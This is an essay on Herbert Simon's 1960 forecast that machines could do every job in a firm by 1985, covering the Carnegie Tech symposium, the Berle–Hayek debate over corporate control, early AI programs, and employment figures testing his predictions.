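# Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast of the machine-managed corporation of 1985

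## The 1960 symposium and its forecasts of who would control the corporation

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology's business school in Pittsburgh, published "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay forecasting what computers would be able to do in firms by 1985 and what work people would still do there. Simon expected machines to be technically capable of every job in a firm by then. He did not conclude that firms would use them for every job, because a machine that can do a job may still be less economical than a person.

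Simon's essay came out of a symposium where other speakers discussed who would control the large corporation of 1985 and for whose benefit, a question that had little to do with computers.

### The school and the book

Carnegie Tech, now Carnegie Mellon University, founded its Graduate School of Industrial Administration in 1949. The first dean, the economist George Leland Bach, wanted a business school built on mathematics and social science. The school also had an IBM 650 computer in its basement. A draft Wikipedia article on the school quotes Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell as saying that nobody objected to this because the campus's electrical engineers mostly wanted to avoid maintaining the machine.

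For the school's tenth anniversary, Bach and Melvin Anshen held a symposium on what the corporation would be like in 25 years. McGraw-Hill published the papers in 1960 as the 253-page *Management and Corporations, 1985*, edited by Anshen and Bach. According to a bookseller's description, the fifteen participants included scholars, lawyers, business leaders, philosophers and theologians. The editors set the question in Simon's title, according to the economist Richard Langlois, who calls the paper "marvelous but somewhat neglected" in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

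### Simon and the computers of 1960

Simon trained as a political scientist and studied how people in organizations actually make decisions. His best-known idea, bounded rationality, is that people have too little information and time to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. Economists were slow to adopt this idea. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon still complained that the theory of how firms decide was "weak and backward", and that most of the people studying it came from outside economics.

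By 1960 he was also one of the few people who had made a computer do something that looked like reasoning. Carnegie Mellon University traces its business school's part in the origins of artificial intelligence to his work with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw. Their first program, the Logic Theorist of 1956, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Because trying every possible chain of deductions would have taken far too long, the program started from the theorem and worked backward, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would prove it in a step or two. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

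The General Problem Solver, which followed within a few years, used a method that was not specific to any one subject. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and searched a table for an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference. If something blocked the operation, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and the program applied the same method to it. Both programs were heuristic, meaning that they used rules of thumb to search for a good answer, with no guarantee of finding the best one, or any.

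Firms used their computers for nothing like this. In *Post-Industrial Engineering*, the historian Andrew Mamo (2011) describes a market that IBM dominated, in which only the largest organizations could afford a computer. Typical customers were insurance companies and banks, which mostly wanted to store more records in one place. But Mamo also argues that artificial intelligence grew out of attempts to automate routine office decisions in large organizations. That fits Simon's career, since he came to computers from the study of administration.

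Throughout the 1960 essay, Simon described those decisions as programmed or nonprogrammed. A programmed decision is a routine, recurring one that a set procedure can settle, such as when to reorder stock. A clerk following a rule book makes programmed decisions, so the term does not imply a computer. A nonprogrammed decision, such as whether to enter a new market, is new or ill-defined and has no set procedure. Simon treated the two as ends of a scale, with most real decisions somewhere between.

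For fairly routine decisions, firms had a new tool in operations research, the use of mathematical models to make business decisions. Simon had done some of this work himself in the mid-1950s, when he studied production scheduling with the economists Charles Holt and Franco Modigliani, using a paint factory as their case. Each month the factory had to choose how much to make and how many workers to keep. These choices affected what it spent on wages, overtime, hiring and layoffs, and the expense of holding too much stock or too little. The three men approximated these costs with quadratic functions, so each cost rose with the square of the distance from some ideal level. Minimizing a quadratic function means solving linear equations, so the solution was a simple rule. It set each month's output as a weighted sum of the orders expected over the coming months, the present workforce and the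 stock on hand. A second rule of the same form set the number of workers. Once someone had computed the weights, a clerk could apply both rules with a desk calculator.

Someone has to choose beforehand the single quantity that a model of this kind will minimize or maximize. The paint factory's rule minimized the company's costs, so it included what a layoff cost the company but not what the worker lost. The symposium's lawyers and economists disagreed about who should make that choice.

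### Berle, Hayek and the purpose of the corporation

Two contributors, Adolf Berle and Friedrich Hayek, used the same title, "The Corporation in a Democratic Society". Hayek added a subtitle in which he asked in whose interest the corporation "ought" to be run and in whose interest it "will" be.

Berle had started the argument almost thirty years earlier. He was a law professor at Columbia University and had been one of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal advisers. In 1932 he and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The sociologist Nicholas Gane sets out their case in detail in *Neoliberalism and the Defence of the Corporation* (2022). Berle and Means argued that ownership scattered as large companies sold shares to the public. American Telephone and Telegraph had 10,000 stockholders in 1901 and 642,180 thirty years later. With so many small stockholders,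 none could supervise the managers, so control passed to the managers, who owned too little of the company to gain much by running it for the stockholders. Berle and Means asked whether managers would instead pursue personal profit, prestige, power, or the satisfaction of doing the job well.

In their last chapter, they wrote that it was conceivable, and almost essential if the corporate system was to survive, for management to develop into "a purely neutral technocracy" that balanced the claims of different groups and gave each a share of the income according to public policy. This reads as both a forecast and a recommendation, and Berle spent much of the next three decades separating the two. In the early 1930s he had argued against the Harvard law professor E. Merrick Dodd, who held that managers were trustees for the whole community. Berle feared that managers answerable to everyone would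 in practice answer to no one. In 1954 he conceded that events had settled the argument in Dodd's favor. In 1959 he added that he had been conceding a fact about law and business practice, not endorsing the outcome.

In *Power Without Property* (1959), Berle forecast that control would move again, because pension trusts and mutual funds were buying so much stock that their managers would in time hold the votes to choose boards of directors, whether or not they cared to use them. He recommended that corporate power of any kind should have to be justified to the public. In *A New Look at Management Responsibility* (1962), a lecture at the University of Michigan two years after the symposium, Berle said that big business had a right to exist only under a tacit social contract, and that its right to profits depended on keeping to the terms.

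Hayek, the Austrian-born economist then teaching at the University of Chicago, thought this doctrine dangerous because he wanted to limit corporate power. In the passage that Contemporary Thinkers reprints from *The Corporation in a Democratic Society* (1960), he proposes to confine corporations, much more tightly than the law yet did, to "the profitable use of capital entrusted to the management by the stockholders". A manager who must earn a long-run return on other people's capital has one task, and others can see whether he is doing it. If he may spend that capital on whatever he considers socially desirable, he acquires a power over society that nobody gave him. The legal scholar Shigeki Kusunoki (2016), in *Hayek on Corporate Social Responsibility*, adds that Hayek held corporations to essentially the same moral rules as individuals and objected to an extra, "social" duty on top of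 those rules.

Hayek also thought that shares one company owns in another should carry no vote. The Japanese economist Susumu Egashira (江頭進), in *法人資本主義論* ("On Corporate Capitalism"), describes this as an unexpected side of his thought. Hayek saw no reason to stop companies from holding such shares as investments, and suggested that companies issue a permanent class of non-voting stock for the purpose. A company that votes in another's affairs may be serving its own business at the expense of the one it partly owns, whose managers must then choose between their firm's profit and their shareholder's wishes. Egashira extends this reasoning to institutional investors in general, but the passage he quotes concerns only corporations that own shares in other corporations.

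Egashira also objects that Hayek has no ground to condemn managers who falsify the accounts to hold up the share price, as those of the energy company Enron did around 2000. On this argument, the managers are serving their present stockholders, who have no complaint if the firm recovers before anyone notices. Hayek could appeal to the health of the whole market, but Egashira thinks Hayek's individualism does not allow it. The objection seems too strong, because Hayek asked for a long-run return, which fraud puts at risk, and if Kusunoki reads him correctly, the ordinary rule against deceiving people binds companies too. But "maximize the return to stockholders" still leaves unclear whether the stockholders are those who hold the shares today or those who will buy them next year.

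Hayek's "will" was a conditional forecast that the results would be bad if law and opinion kept encouraging managers to pursue social ends. He did not predict that corporations in 1985 would be serving their stockholders, and his attack on the "fashionable doctrine" suggests he thought the trend was in the opposite direction.

### Who controlled the corporation in 1985

Berle was right that shares would move to institutions such as pension funds, mutual funds and insurance companies, which held less than a fifth of American corporate stock in 1960 and more than a third by 1985. For most of that time they were as passive as small shareholders and sold when they were unhappy. This began to change around 1985. In 1984 the oil company Texaco bought out a threatening investor group, the Bass family, at a price it offered to no other shareholder. California's pension funds held a great deal of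 Texaco stock, and the state's treasurer, Jesse Unruh, responded by founding the Council of Institutional Investors with other public pension officials in January 1985.

Neither man's forecast made much allowance for hostile takeovers. A bidder who thought a company was badly run or undervalued could bypass its managers and offer to buy stock directly from the shareholders, often with borrowed money. Institutional ownership made this far easier, because a few dozen fund managers could sell the bidder shares once held by hundreds of thousands of families. Size offered little protection. Gulf Oil, one of the largest companies in the country, sold itself to Chevron in 1984 for about $13 billion to escape the investor T. Boone Pickens. Managers still ran nearly every large firm, as Berle and Means had described, but they could now lose control within weeks if the share price fell.

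Professional opinion was shifting as well. In 1981 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, still said managers should balance stockholders against other groups, a view close to Berle's neutral technocracy. The following year the Hoover Institution sponsored a conference at Stanford University to reconsider Berle and Means's book after fifty years. Means attended, aged 86; Berle had died in 1971. Gane regards the meeting as a turning point in the defense of the corporation against regulation. Its most influential papers were by Michael Jensen and Eugene Fama, who treated the separation of ownership and control as an agency problem. In their account, managers are the stockholders' agents, and contracts, incentives and oversight can lead them to maximize the firm's value. Gane presents Jensen as putting into practice Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that the social responsibility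 of business is to increase its profits. Gane also says that Hayek endorsed Friedman's view, but Hayek's thesis came first. It dates from the 1960 symposium, and the page Gane cites was in print by 1967.

Judges were less decided than the economists. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Supreme Court had to rule in 1985 on how far directors could go in resisting a bid. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, which arose from another of Pickens's campaigns, the court let an oil company's directors fight him off. It said that in weighing the threat they could consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. That November, in *Moran v. Household International*, it approved the "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. The same month it ruled against the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon, and it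 explained in a written opinion the next spring that once a company is up for sale, the directors' duty is to get the stockholders the best price. Pennsylvania had meanwhile passed a law in 1983 that expressly allowed directors to consider employees, suppliers and communities. Directors in 1985 therefore had much of the discretion that Hayek wanted to abolish, but they lost most of it once their company was up for sale.

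Hayek's voting rule was not adopted. American companies could still vote the shares they held in other companies, and corporate takeovers depended on this, because a company that buys shares to gain control needs their votes. Under his proposal, Chevron could have owned every share of Gulf and still been unable to elect a director. Hayek wanted managers to pursue the stockholders' return, and much of the pressure on them to do so came from takeovers that relied on the voting he had wanted to ban.

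## The claim that machines could do every job in a firm

Simon made three claims about capability in his essay, each with a deadline. Langlois quotes all three. On page 22 Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Within the same period he expected a thoroughly tested theory of human thinking, including how it interacts with "emotions, attitudes, and values". He set the shortest deadline on page 32, writing that it would be surprising if computers did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within the next decade, by about 1970. He also wrote there that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

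The first claim covers every function in a firm, including manual work. Together, the passages give a rough timetable in which machines match the abilities of the human brain by 1970 and those of the body some years later, and can do every job well before 1985.

Simon distinguished what machines could do from what firms would use them for, so a firm full of human workers in 1985 would not have disproved his claim. Only a job that no machine could be made to do at any price would disprove it. Laboratory results are therefore as relevant as business practice.

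### Why Simon expected the brain to come first

Simon and Newell thought that the mind works by processing symbols. It stores patterns that stand for things, compares them and rearranges them according to rules. A computer can do the same with words, chess positions or numbers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, give the general form of this idea as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system that processes symbols in this way has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. If that is right, the remaining work is to find out which rules of thumb people use and write them into programs.

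Simon believed this work was well under way. He had made the case on November 14, 1957, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes much of it. The speech separates well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones. A problem may be ill-structured because it calls for words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, because its goal is vague, or because nobody has a workable method of calculation. Operations research dealt with well-structured problems, while most of an executive's important decisions were closer to ill-structured ones.

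Simon and Newell argued that heuristic programs had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. They admitted that examples were "still very few". Apart from their own Logic Theorist, they could point to a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played fair checkers, and one that designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was also impressed, writing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that a geometry program proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

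None of this helped machines perceive or handle physical objects. A program can reason about an egg only after something has found the egg, and it needs a hand to pick the egg up without breaking it.

### The "within twenty years" sentence

Simon's forecast is better known in another form, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". *Herbert A. Simon*, AGIRecord's web page on the forecast, attributes the sentence to Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965).

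That book was largely a reprint. The New York Public Library's *Research Catalog* lists three parts: an essay on the long-run economic effects of automation, the corporation essay, and Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960 as a separate 50-page book. A blog post from AIWS.net, *This week in The History of AI*, places the sentence in *The New Science*. The page numbers support this, since writers who quote the 1965 book usually cite page 96 of 111, and *The New Science* is the last part. The sentence therefore most likely dates from 1960, the same year as the corporation essay, which would make its deadline 1980, not 1985.

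Twenty years is roughly consistent with "much less than twenty-five". But "any work a man can do" is broader than the essay's claim about functions in organizations, since it also includes raising a child or fixing one's own roof. Quoted alone, the sentence also sounds like a forecast of mass replacement, which Simon did not make.

### What machines could do by 1985

Simon's timing is easiest to check in chess. In the 1957 speech he forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of statements about programs. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that, with three years left, Simon still stood by all four forecasts. Burck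 added that no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice.

Chess programs improved a great deal after that, and in 1983 one called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States. But in June 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that November, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game.

The best chess programs had also moved away from Simon's approach of using human rules of thumb. Simon told a business audience in 1983 that these programs typically examined half a million to a million possibilities before a move, while a person probably looked at no more than 100 (Staples 1983, *Computer Intelligence*). He had expected human rules of thumb to carry over from chess to management. Fast search does not carry over in the same way, because nobody can list all the permitted options in a task such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

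The computers of 1985 could handle language when people had narrowed the task. A Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French, a job with a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. IBM's experimental dictation system recognized about 5,000 words if the speaker paused after each one. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known checkers program, was considered a moderate among AI researchers. He had told Burck that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees, but no computer could do that in 1985.

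Simon himself gave the best evidence against his forecast on vision and robots. In the 1983 talk he said that looking around a room, seeing the people in it and counting them was "beyond—or at—the frontier" of robotics. Robots also needed hands strong and light enough not to break every egg they picked up. Until then, people had mostly made machines useful by smoothing the surroundings, for instance by leveling a floor so that a device could roll across it. He told anyone worried about a world full of robots not to expect one soon.

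Two years before the deadline, Simon was describing ordinary human functions that no machine could perform, which is enough to refute the first claim. The claim about the brain had failed earlier. By 1983 researchers had built expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task, and Simon thought one of them, Caduceus, was good enough at internal medicine for a physician to consult on a hard case. But Caduceus could only diagnose, and Simon had promised in the essay that machines would match the brain's problem-solving capabilities in general.

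The third claim, about a theory of thinking, did better. Simon and the psychologist William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters placed 24 or 25 pieces correctly and weekend players six or seven. When the pieces were placed at random, the grandmasters did hardly better than the weekend players, so their advantage lay in recognizing familiar patterns. Findings like this supported the theory, but psychologists accepted it slowly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein link its acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in psychologists' laboratories in the late 1970s. Newell also had doubts, complaining in 1973 that psychologists kept testing one pair of opposites after another, such as serial against parallel processing, and that matters only grew "muddier and muddier".

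The theory was also supposed to cover emotions, attitudes and values, but it fell well short there. In 1994 Simon still described computer simulation of emotion as much cruder than simulation of thinking. Nobody had a wholly general theory of thinking by 1990 either. *Allen Newell*, a National Academy of Sciences memoir, describes Newell's last book, published that year, as recording progress toward one.

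### Dreyfus's objection and Simon's defense

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the whole approach would stall. He was writing for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had each started impressively and then met unexpected difficulty. Simon's own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

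Dreyfus thought the difficulty was one of kind. He named three things people do that he believed no digital program could:

- They are dimly aware of many cues without attending to each, as when a chess player senses a weak spot before examining it. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness.
- They see what is essential in a problem without trying every possibility.
- They understand an ambiguous remark from its context without listing all its meanings.

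If intelligence depends on these abilities, early success with logic puzzles is weak evidence that machines could manage a firm. Dreyfus concluded that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

Simon angrily said he resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". He gave a more considered answer in an interview with the magazine *Omni*, Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994). He argued that intuition is recognition, because an expert has stored thousands of patterns and, on noticing a cue, recalls what they know about it, as when a doctor recognizes measles. A computer can also store patterns and cues.

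The chess experiments support Simon's account of what experts do, but they do not show that programmers could find all those patterns and write them down. Programmers never managed this for everyday knowledge. The systems that eventually handled ambiguous language were neural networks, which learn patterns from huge numbers of examples. Dreyfus was therefore right that hand-written rules would stall, but wrong about the hardware, because these networks run on digital computers.

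When Stewart raised the "rosy predictions" of AI researchers, Simon defended his four forecasts of 1957. He conceded that one could quibble over the word "most" in the psychology forecast, but said that otherwise only chess had failed. He had been "off by a factor of four" there, because it would take 40 years instead of 10. He explained that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. His revised date was exactly right, as IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

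The other three successes are weaker than he made them sound. Gigerenzer and Goldstein count the psychology forecast as a failure, which is reasonable because the forecast depended on the word "most". As evidence for the music forecast, Simon said he had played computer compositions to professional musicians without telling them the source, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. But Simon had already mentioned in his 1957 speech a computer at the University of Illinois whose music a competent judge found "aesthetically interesting", so fulfilling the forecast required little that was new. For the theorem forecast, Simon named no theorem in the interview.

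More importantly, the 1960 essay did not come up. Langlois writes that Simon thought "all of his predictions" had come true except the one about chess, but Simon was talking only about the four from 1957. His defense does not work for the essay, because multiplying the ten years it gave computers to match the brain by four gives 2000, and they could not match the brain's general problem-solving then either. Stewart also asked whether a program could have come up with bounded rationality. Simon said that one could in principle, but that he did not know how to write it "this month". By his own account, the capability he had expected by 1970 did not exist in 1994.

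A lack of research effort does not explain much of the forecast's error either. Machine translation was well funded and still disappointed its backers, which suggests that Simon misjudged how hard the problems were as well as how many people would work on them.

### Brain and hands in late 2026

Researchers can now test the part of the claim about the brain fairly directly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

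That is a large gain in thirteen months, but the agent still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects, all of which a person can do at a computer. Sixty-six years after the essay, machines cannot perform every function in a firm, although they are quickly closing the gap on this kind of work.

Robots' hands are still limited. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses. Vulcan is an advance on the robots of 1983, but it does one job in a building that Amazon laid out for machines. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

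So Simon was probably right that machines would match the brain before the hands, but his order looks more doubtful for the eyes and legs. By 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a human volunteer at labeling photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, and since 2020 Boston Dynamics has sold a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. Labeling photographs is only a small part of what a worker's eyes do, and a robot that can walk across a building site can't necessarily do anything useful there. Still, machines could label photographs and cross rough ground years before an AI agent could complete a tenth of the freelance projects.

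## The forecast of which jobs people would keep

Simon did not expect mass unemployment, even if machines could do every job in a firm. He reasoned from comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries in the early nineteenth century. Each party should do what it is relatively better at, even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because she can spend that time on legal work.

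In a short 1959 RAND paper, *What have computers to do with management?*, Simon and Newell had already treated the choice between people and computers as largely economic. The abstract predicts that, as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice will depend less on what is feasible and more on the economic and other consequences. Simon quantified the idea in his 1960 essay.

### Bookkeepers, stenographers and the price of a computer

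In a passage on page 25 that Langlois quotes, Simon supposed that computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers, who took down speech in shorthand and typed it up. He concluded that the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees would fall and the number of stenographers would rise.

A firm might need 2,000 hours of bookkeeping and 200 hours of dictation a week, and have two hours of computer time, enough for either job but not both. If it uses the computer for dictation, it must still pay for 2,000 hours of bookkeeping. If it uses the computer for bookkeeping, it pays for only 200 hours of stenography. The stenographers keep their jobs, even though the computer could do their work, because an hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of labor on bookkeeping and only 100 on dictation.

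This works only while computer time is scarce. With four hours a week, the firm could replace both groups, and whether it buys the extra two hours depends on the price. Suppose that an hour of computer time costs $200 and that bookkeepers and stenographers both earn $2 an hour. An hour of computing replaces $2,000 of bookkeepers' wages but only $200 of stenographers' wages, so the firm has no reason to automate dictation. If the price of computing falls to $20, stenographers can compete only by working for less than 20 cents an hour.

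A firm can use comparative advantage to decide which work to leave to people, but that work may not pay enough to live on. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced on farms. A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kind of farm work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding the horse.

The argument also requires that bookkeepers can learn stenography, wages can adjust, and customers will buy the extra output. Simon was optimistic about all three. As a contributor to The New York Review of Books explained at the time, he called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. He expected computers to do revolutionary things, and the relative prices of labor and capital to decide where firms used them.

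### Flexible machines and simplified surroundings

Simon's forecast of particular jobs depended on where people had an advantage over machines. He wrote on page 31 that machines had already taken over the supply of power and many simple, repetitive tasks done with the eyes, brain and hands. People, he wrote, kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a general-purpose problem solver, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking to wherever these abilities were needed, even over rough ground.

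All of these are ways of coping with variety. Simon pointed out on page 33 that instead of building a machine flexible enough for its surroundings, an engineer can simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine will do. Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. The first western explorers walked and climbed, relying on the flexibility of the human body. Later the railroad companies laid tracks, which removed nearly all the variety from the ground. A locomotive that could not have crossed a ditch could then pull heavy loads at high speed.

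Like railway track, an assembly line is expensive to build, so it pays only if the factory makes a great many of the same thing. Because the line is fast and inflexible, anything its designers did not expect can stop it. Firms therefore surround it with people who deal with the unexpected, whom Langlois calls buffers. Offices have buffers too. A professor who grades an essay turns something complicated into a letter that the registrar's office can process by routine.

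Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, describe a repair call from June 2003 that shows both approaches. Speech-recognition software took the order for a broken ice-maker. It could do this because the caller only had to choose an appliance, a part and a time from menus it read out. It could not take down a street address, so the technician had to phone for directions. He then did the repair himself, in an ordinary house not laid out for a robot.

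On this view, whether a job survives depends partly on how cheaply someone can rearrange the work, which is not always obvious in advance. Langlois says that the Automat, a restaurant where customers took their food from coin-operated compartments, failed to replace waiters, while cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers. The reduction in tellers came late, if at all, since American banks employed far more of them in 1985 than in 1970.

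### The forecasts and the employment figures

As Langlois and Levy and Murnane report them, Simon's forecasts for the main kinds of work were these:

- Factory operatives and clerks would make up a smaller share of the workforce. Some people would go on doing small tasks of hand and eye that were not worth automating.
- Firms would still need maintenance workers to prevent breakdowns and deal with them, although Langlois reads Simon as expecting routine maintenance to shrink eventually.
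- More people would design products, production processes and organizations.
- A larger fraction of all workers would be in jobs where face-to-face "personal service" was important. Simon was confident of this but "far less confident" about which jobs they would be. He suggested that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

Simon made separate forecasts about what managers would do, but the number of managers belongs in the same comparison. The figures below are percentages of all employed Americans, from the monthly household survey that the government uses to measure unemployment.

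| Occupation | 1960 | 1982 | 1985, new categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional and technical | 11.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| Managers, except on farms | 10.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sales | 6.4 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Clerical | 14.8 | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Craft and repair | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Operatives and laborers, except on farms | 23.6 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| Service | 12.2 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Farming (from 1983, also forestry and fishing) | 7.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

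The survey adopted new occupational categories in January 1983, so 1982 is the last year that can be compared directly with 1960. The change matters most for sales. The recorded share of workers in sales nearly doubled by 1985, mostly because the new system moved cashiers there from clerical work, along with many shopkeepers and store supervisors who had counted as managers. Under the old definitions the share hardly moved, so the change Simon guessed at for salesmen mostly did not happen.

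Simon was right on the broadest point, that people would still have jobs. About 66 million Americans were employed in 1960 and 107 million in 1985, and the employed share of the adult population rose from 56% to 60%. Unemployment also rose, from 5.5% to 7.2%, but this was far from the jobless economy that some of his contemporaries feared.

He was also right that factory work would shrink as a share of all jobs. Operatives, the people who ran machines, assembled goods or drove trucks, fell from 18.2% of workers in 1960 to 12.9% in 1982. Their number rose from about 12 million to nearly 13 million over the same period, even though 1982 was a recession year, but the rest of the workforce grew much faster. Imports and simpler machinery also held down factory employment, so computers don't explain all of the decline in share.

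Simon's forecast of more designers fits the growth of professional and technical work, the largest gain in the table, though that category includes teachers and nurses as well as engineers. But he also believed that computers would match the brain's problem-solving by about 1970. If they had, people's advantage should have shifted toward work that needs hands and legs. His forecast of more designers probably did well partly because computers did not advance as quickly as he expected.

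Maintenance is harder to judge. Mechanics and repairers made up about 4% of workers in 1985, probably a little more than in 1960, but the craft category that includes them shrank slightly because it also covers carpenters, machinists and other trades.

Face-to-face service did grow, although the official categories do not measure it directly. The service group rose only modestly because servants in private households fell from 3% of workers to about 1% by 1982, while other service workers, such as waiters, nursing aides and guards, rose from about 9% to nearly 13%. Teachers, nurses and doctors, whom the survey counts as professionals, also work face to face, and their numbers grew quickly. Simon was right to be confident about the general direction but cautious about particular jobs.

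### Clerks in 1985

Simon's forecast about clerks was wrong for 1985. The clerical share of employment rose by almost four percentage points between 1960 and 1982, more than the share of any other group except professional and technical workers.

Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, followed the trend over a longer period. Clerks were just under one in ten American workers in 1940 and about one in five in 1980. Their share grew more slowly in the 1970s and stopped growing after 1980. The number of clerks fell from 1981 to 1982, which had not happened in any earlier recession in the Hunts' data, apart from an oddity in the 1971 figures. The clerical share dipped again in 1984, but they did not take this as proof that office machines were replacing clerks, because the share normally dips in a recovery, when factories rehire production workers.

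In December 1985, the target year of Simon's forecast, the Office of Technology Assessment published *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000*, which two congressional committees had requested. The Office found that most American workers were by then white-collar and that about 45% worked in offices. It described office work as a large and growing part of every industry, and treated the loss of office jobs as a possibility for the years up to 2000.

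Clerical work did decline after 1985, at least as a share of employment. In the new occupational categories, clerical workers were 16.3% of the employed in 1983 and 16.2% in 1985, but under 14% by 2000.

One reason for the delay is that computers were slow to reach clerks' desks. Hunt and Hunt cite a survey suggesting that nearly a quarter of secretaries had direct access to a word processor by late 1982. American sales of computers priced under $20,000 then rose from 735,000 in 1982 to 2.14 million in 1984, though some of those went to homes. The other reason was demand for information. The Office of Technology Assessment's analysts expected cheaper information to lead organizations to gather more of it and find new uses for it. Hunt and Hunt thought this had already happened, since computers had produced "a veritable mountain of paper reports" and employers had needed more clerks to handle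 it. If computers make each report cheaper and managers ask for many more reports, the number of clerks can rise even though each clerk does more.

The two clerical jobs in Simon's example changed in the opposite direction from the one he described. He had chosen the computer speeds only for illustration, but the number of stenographers roughly halved between 1972 and 1982, while the number of bookkeepers grew about as fast as total employment. Hunt and Hunt attribute the loss of stenographers to dictation equipment. Simon had compared stenographers with a computer able to take dictation, but tape recorders came into use first. An executive could record a letter for a typist to play back later, so nobody had to take it down in shorthand and no machine had to understand it. This is Simon's second way of automating, in which someone simplifies the task so that a simple machine is enough.

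### Why later writers judged the forecast so favorably

Langlois, writing in a journal issue in memory of Simon, says the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well" and credits Simon with clearly foreseeing the service economy. His case is mostly theoretical. He explains why people should end up in flexible work and machines in routine work, but gives no employment figures for 1960 or 1985.

Levy and Murnane go further, writing that Simon would have won a prize for foretelling the future of work if there had been one. They credit him with predicting that the mix of jobs would shift away from blue-collar and clerical work, where others predicted mass unemployment, and with foreseeing the growth of face-to-face service. They also point out that the management writer Peter Drucker had predicted in the 1950s that automation would require large numbers of highly trained people.

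Their evidence, however, covers different years from Simon's forecast. They compare 1970, when more than half of employed adults had blue-collar or clerical jobs, with about 2003, when less than 40% did. Combining the two groups also hides Simon's error about clerical work. Between 1960 and 1982 the combined share fell only from 51% to 48%, because growth in clerical work offset more than half of the decline in blue-collar work. Simon was right about the direction of change over forty years, but his forecast for 1985 was wrong about clerks, the workers most directly exposed to computers.

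Most of Simon's forecasts for jobs pointed the right way, so the web page *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* seems too harsh on them when it calls him wrong about the long-term impact of computerization, "but everyone was". The comment is in a one-line note on *The Shape of Automation*, the 1965 book that reprinted the essay.

### Heilbroner on the limits of demand

The economist Robert Heilbroner objected to the forecast in a March 1966 review of Simon's *The Shape of Automation*. He belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of scientists and writers who had warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1964 that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013) quotes the main passages of the review. Even if the economy could employ most people "as psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", Heilbroner wrote, there must be a ceiling on total demand for marketable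 goods and services, and therefore on employment. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. Heilbroner extended the same growth to 2045, which gave $112,000, and found it hard not to imagine a ceiling unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium".

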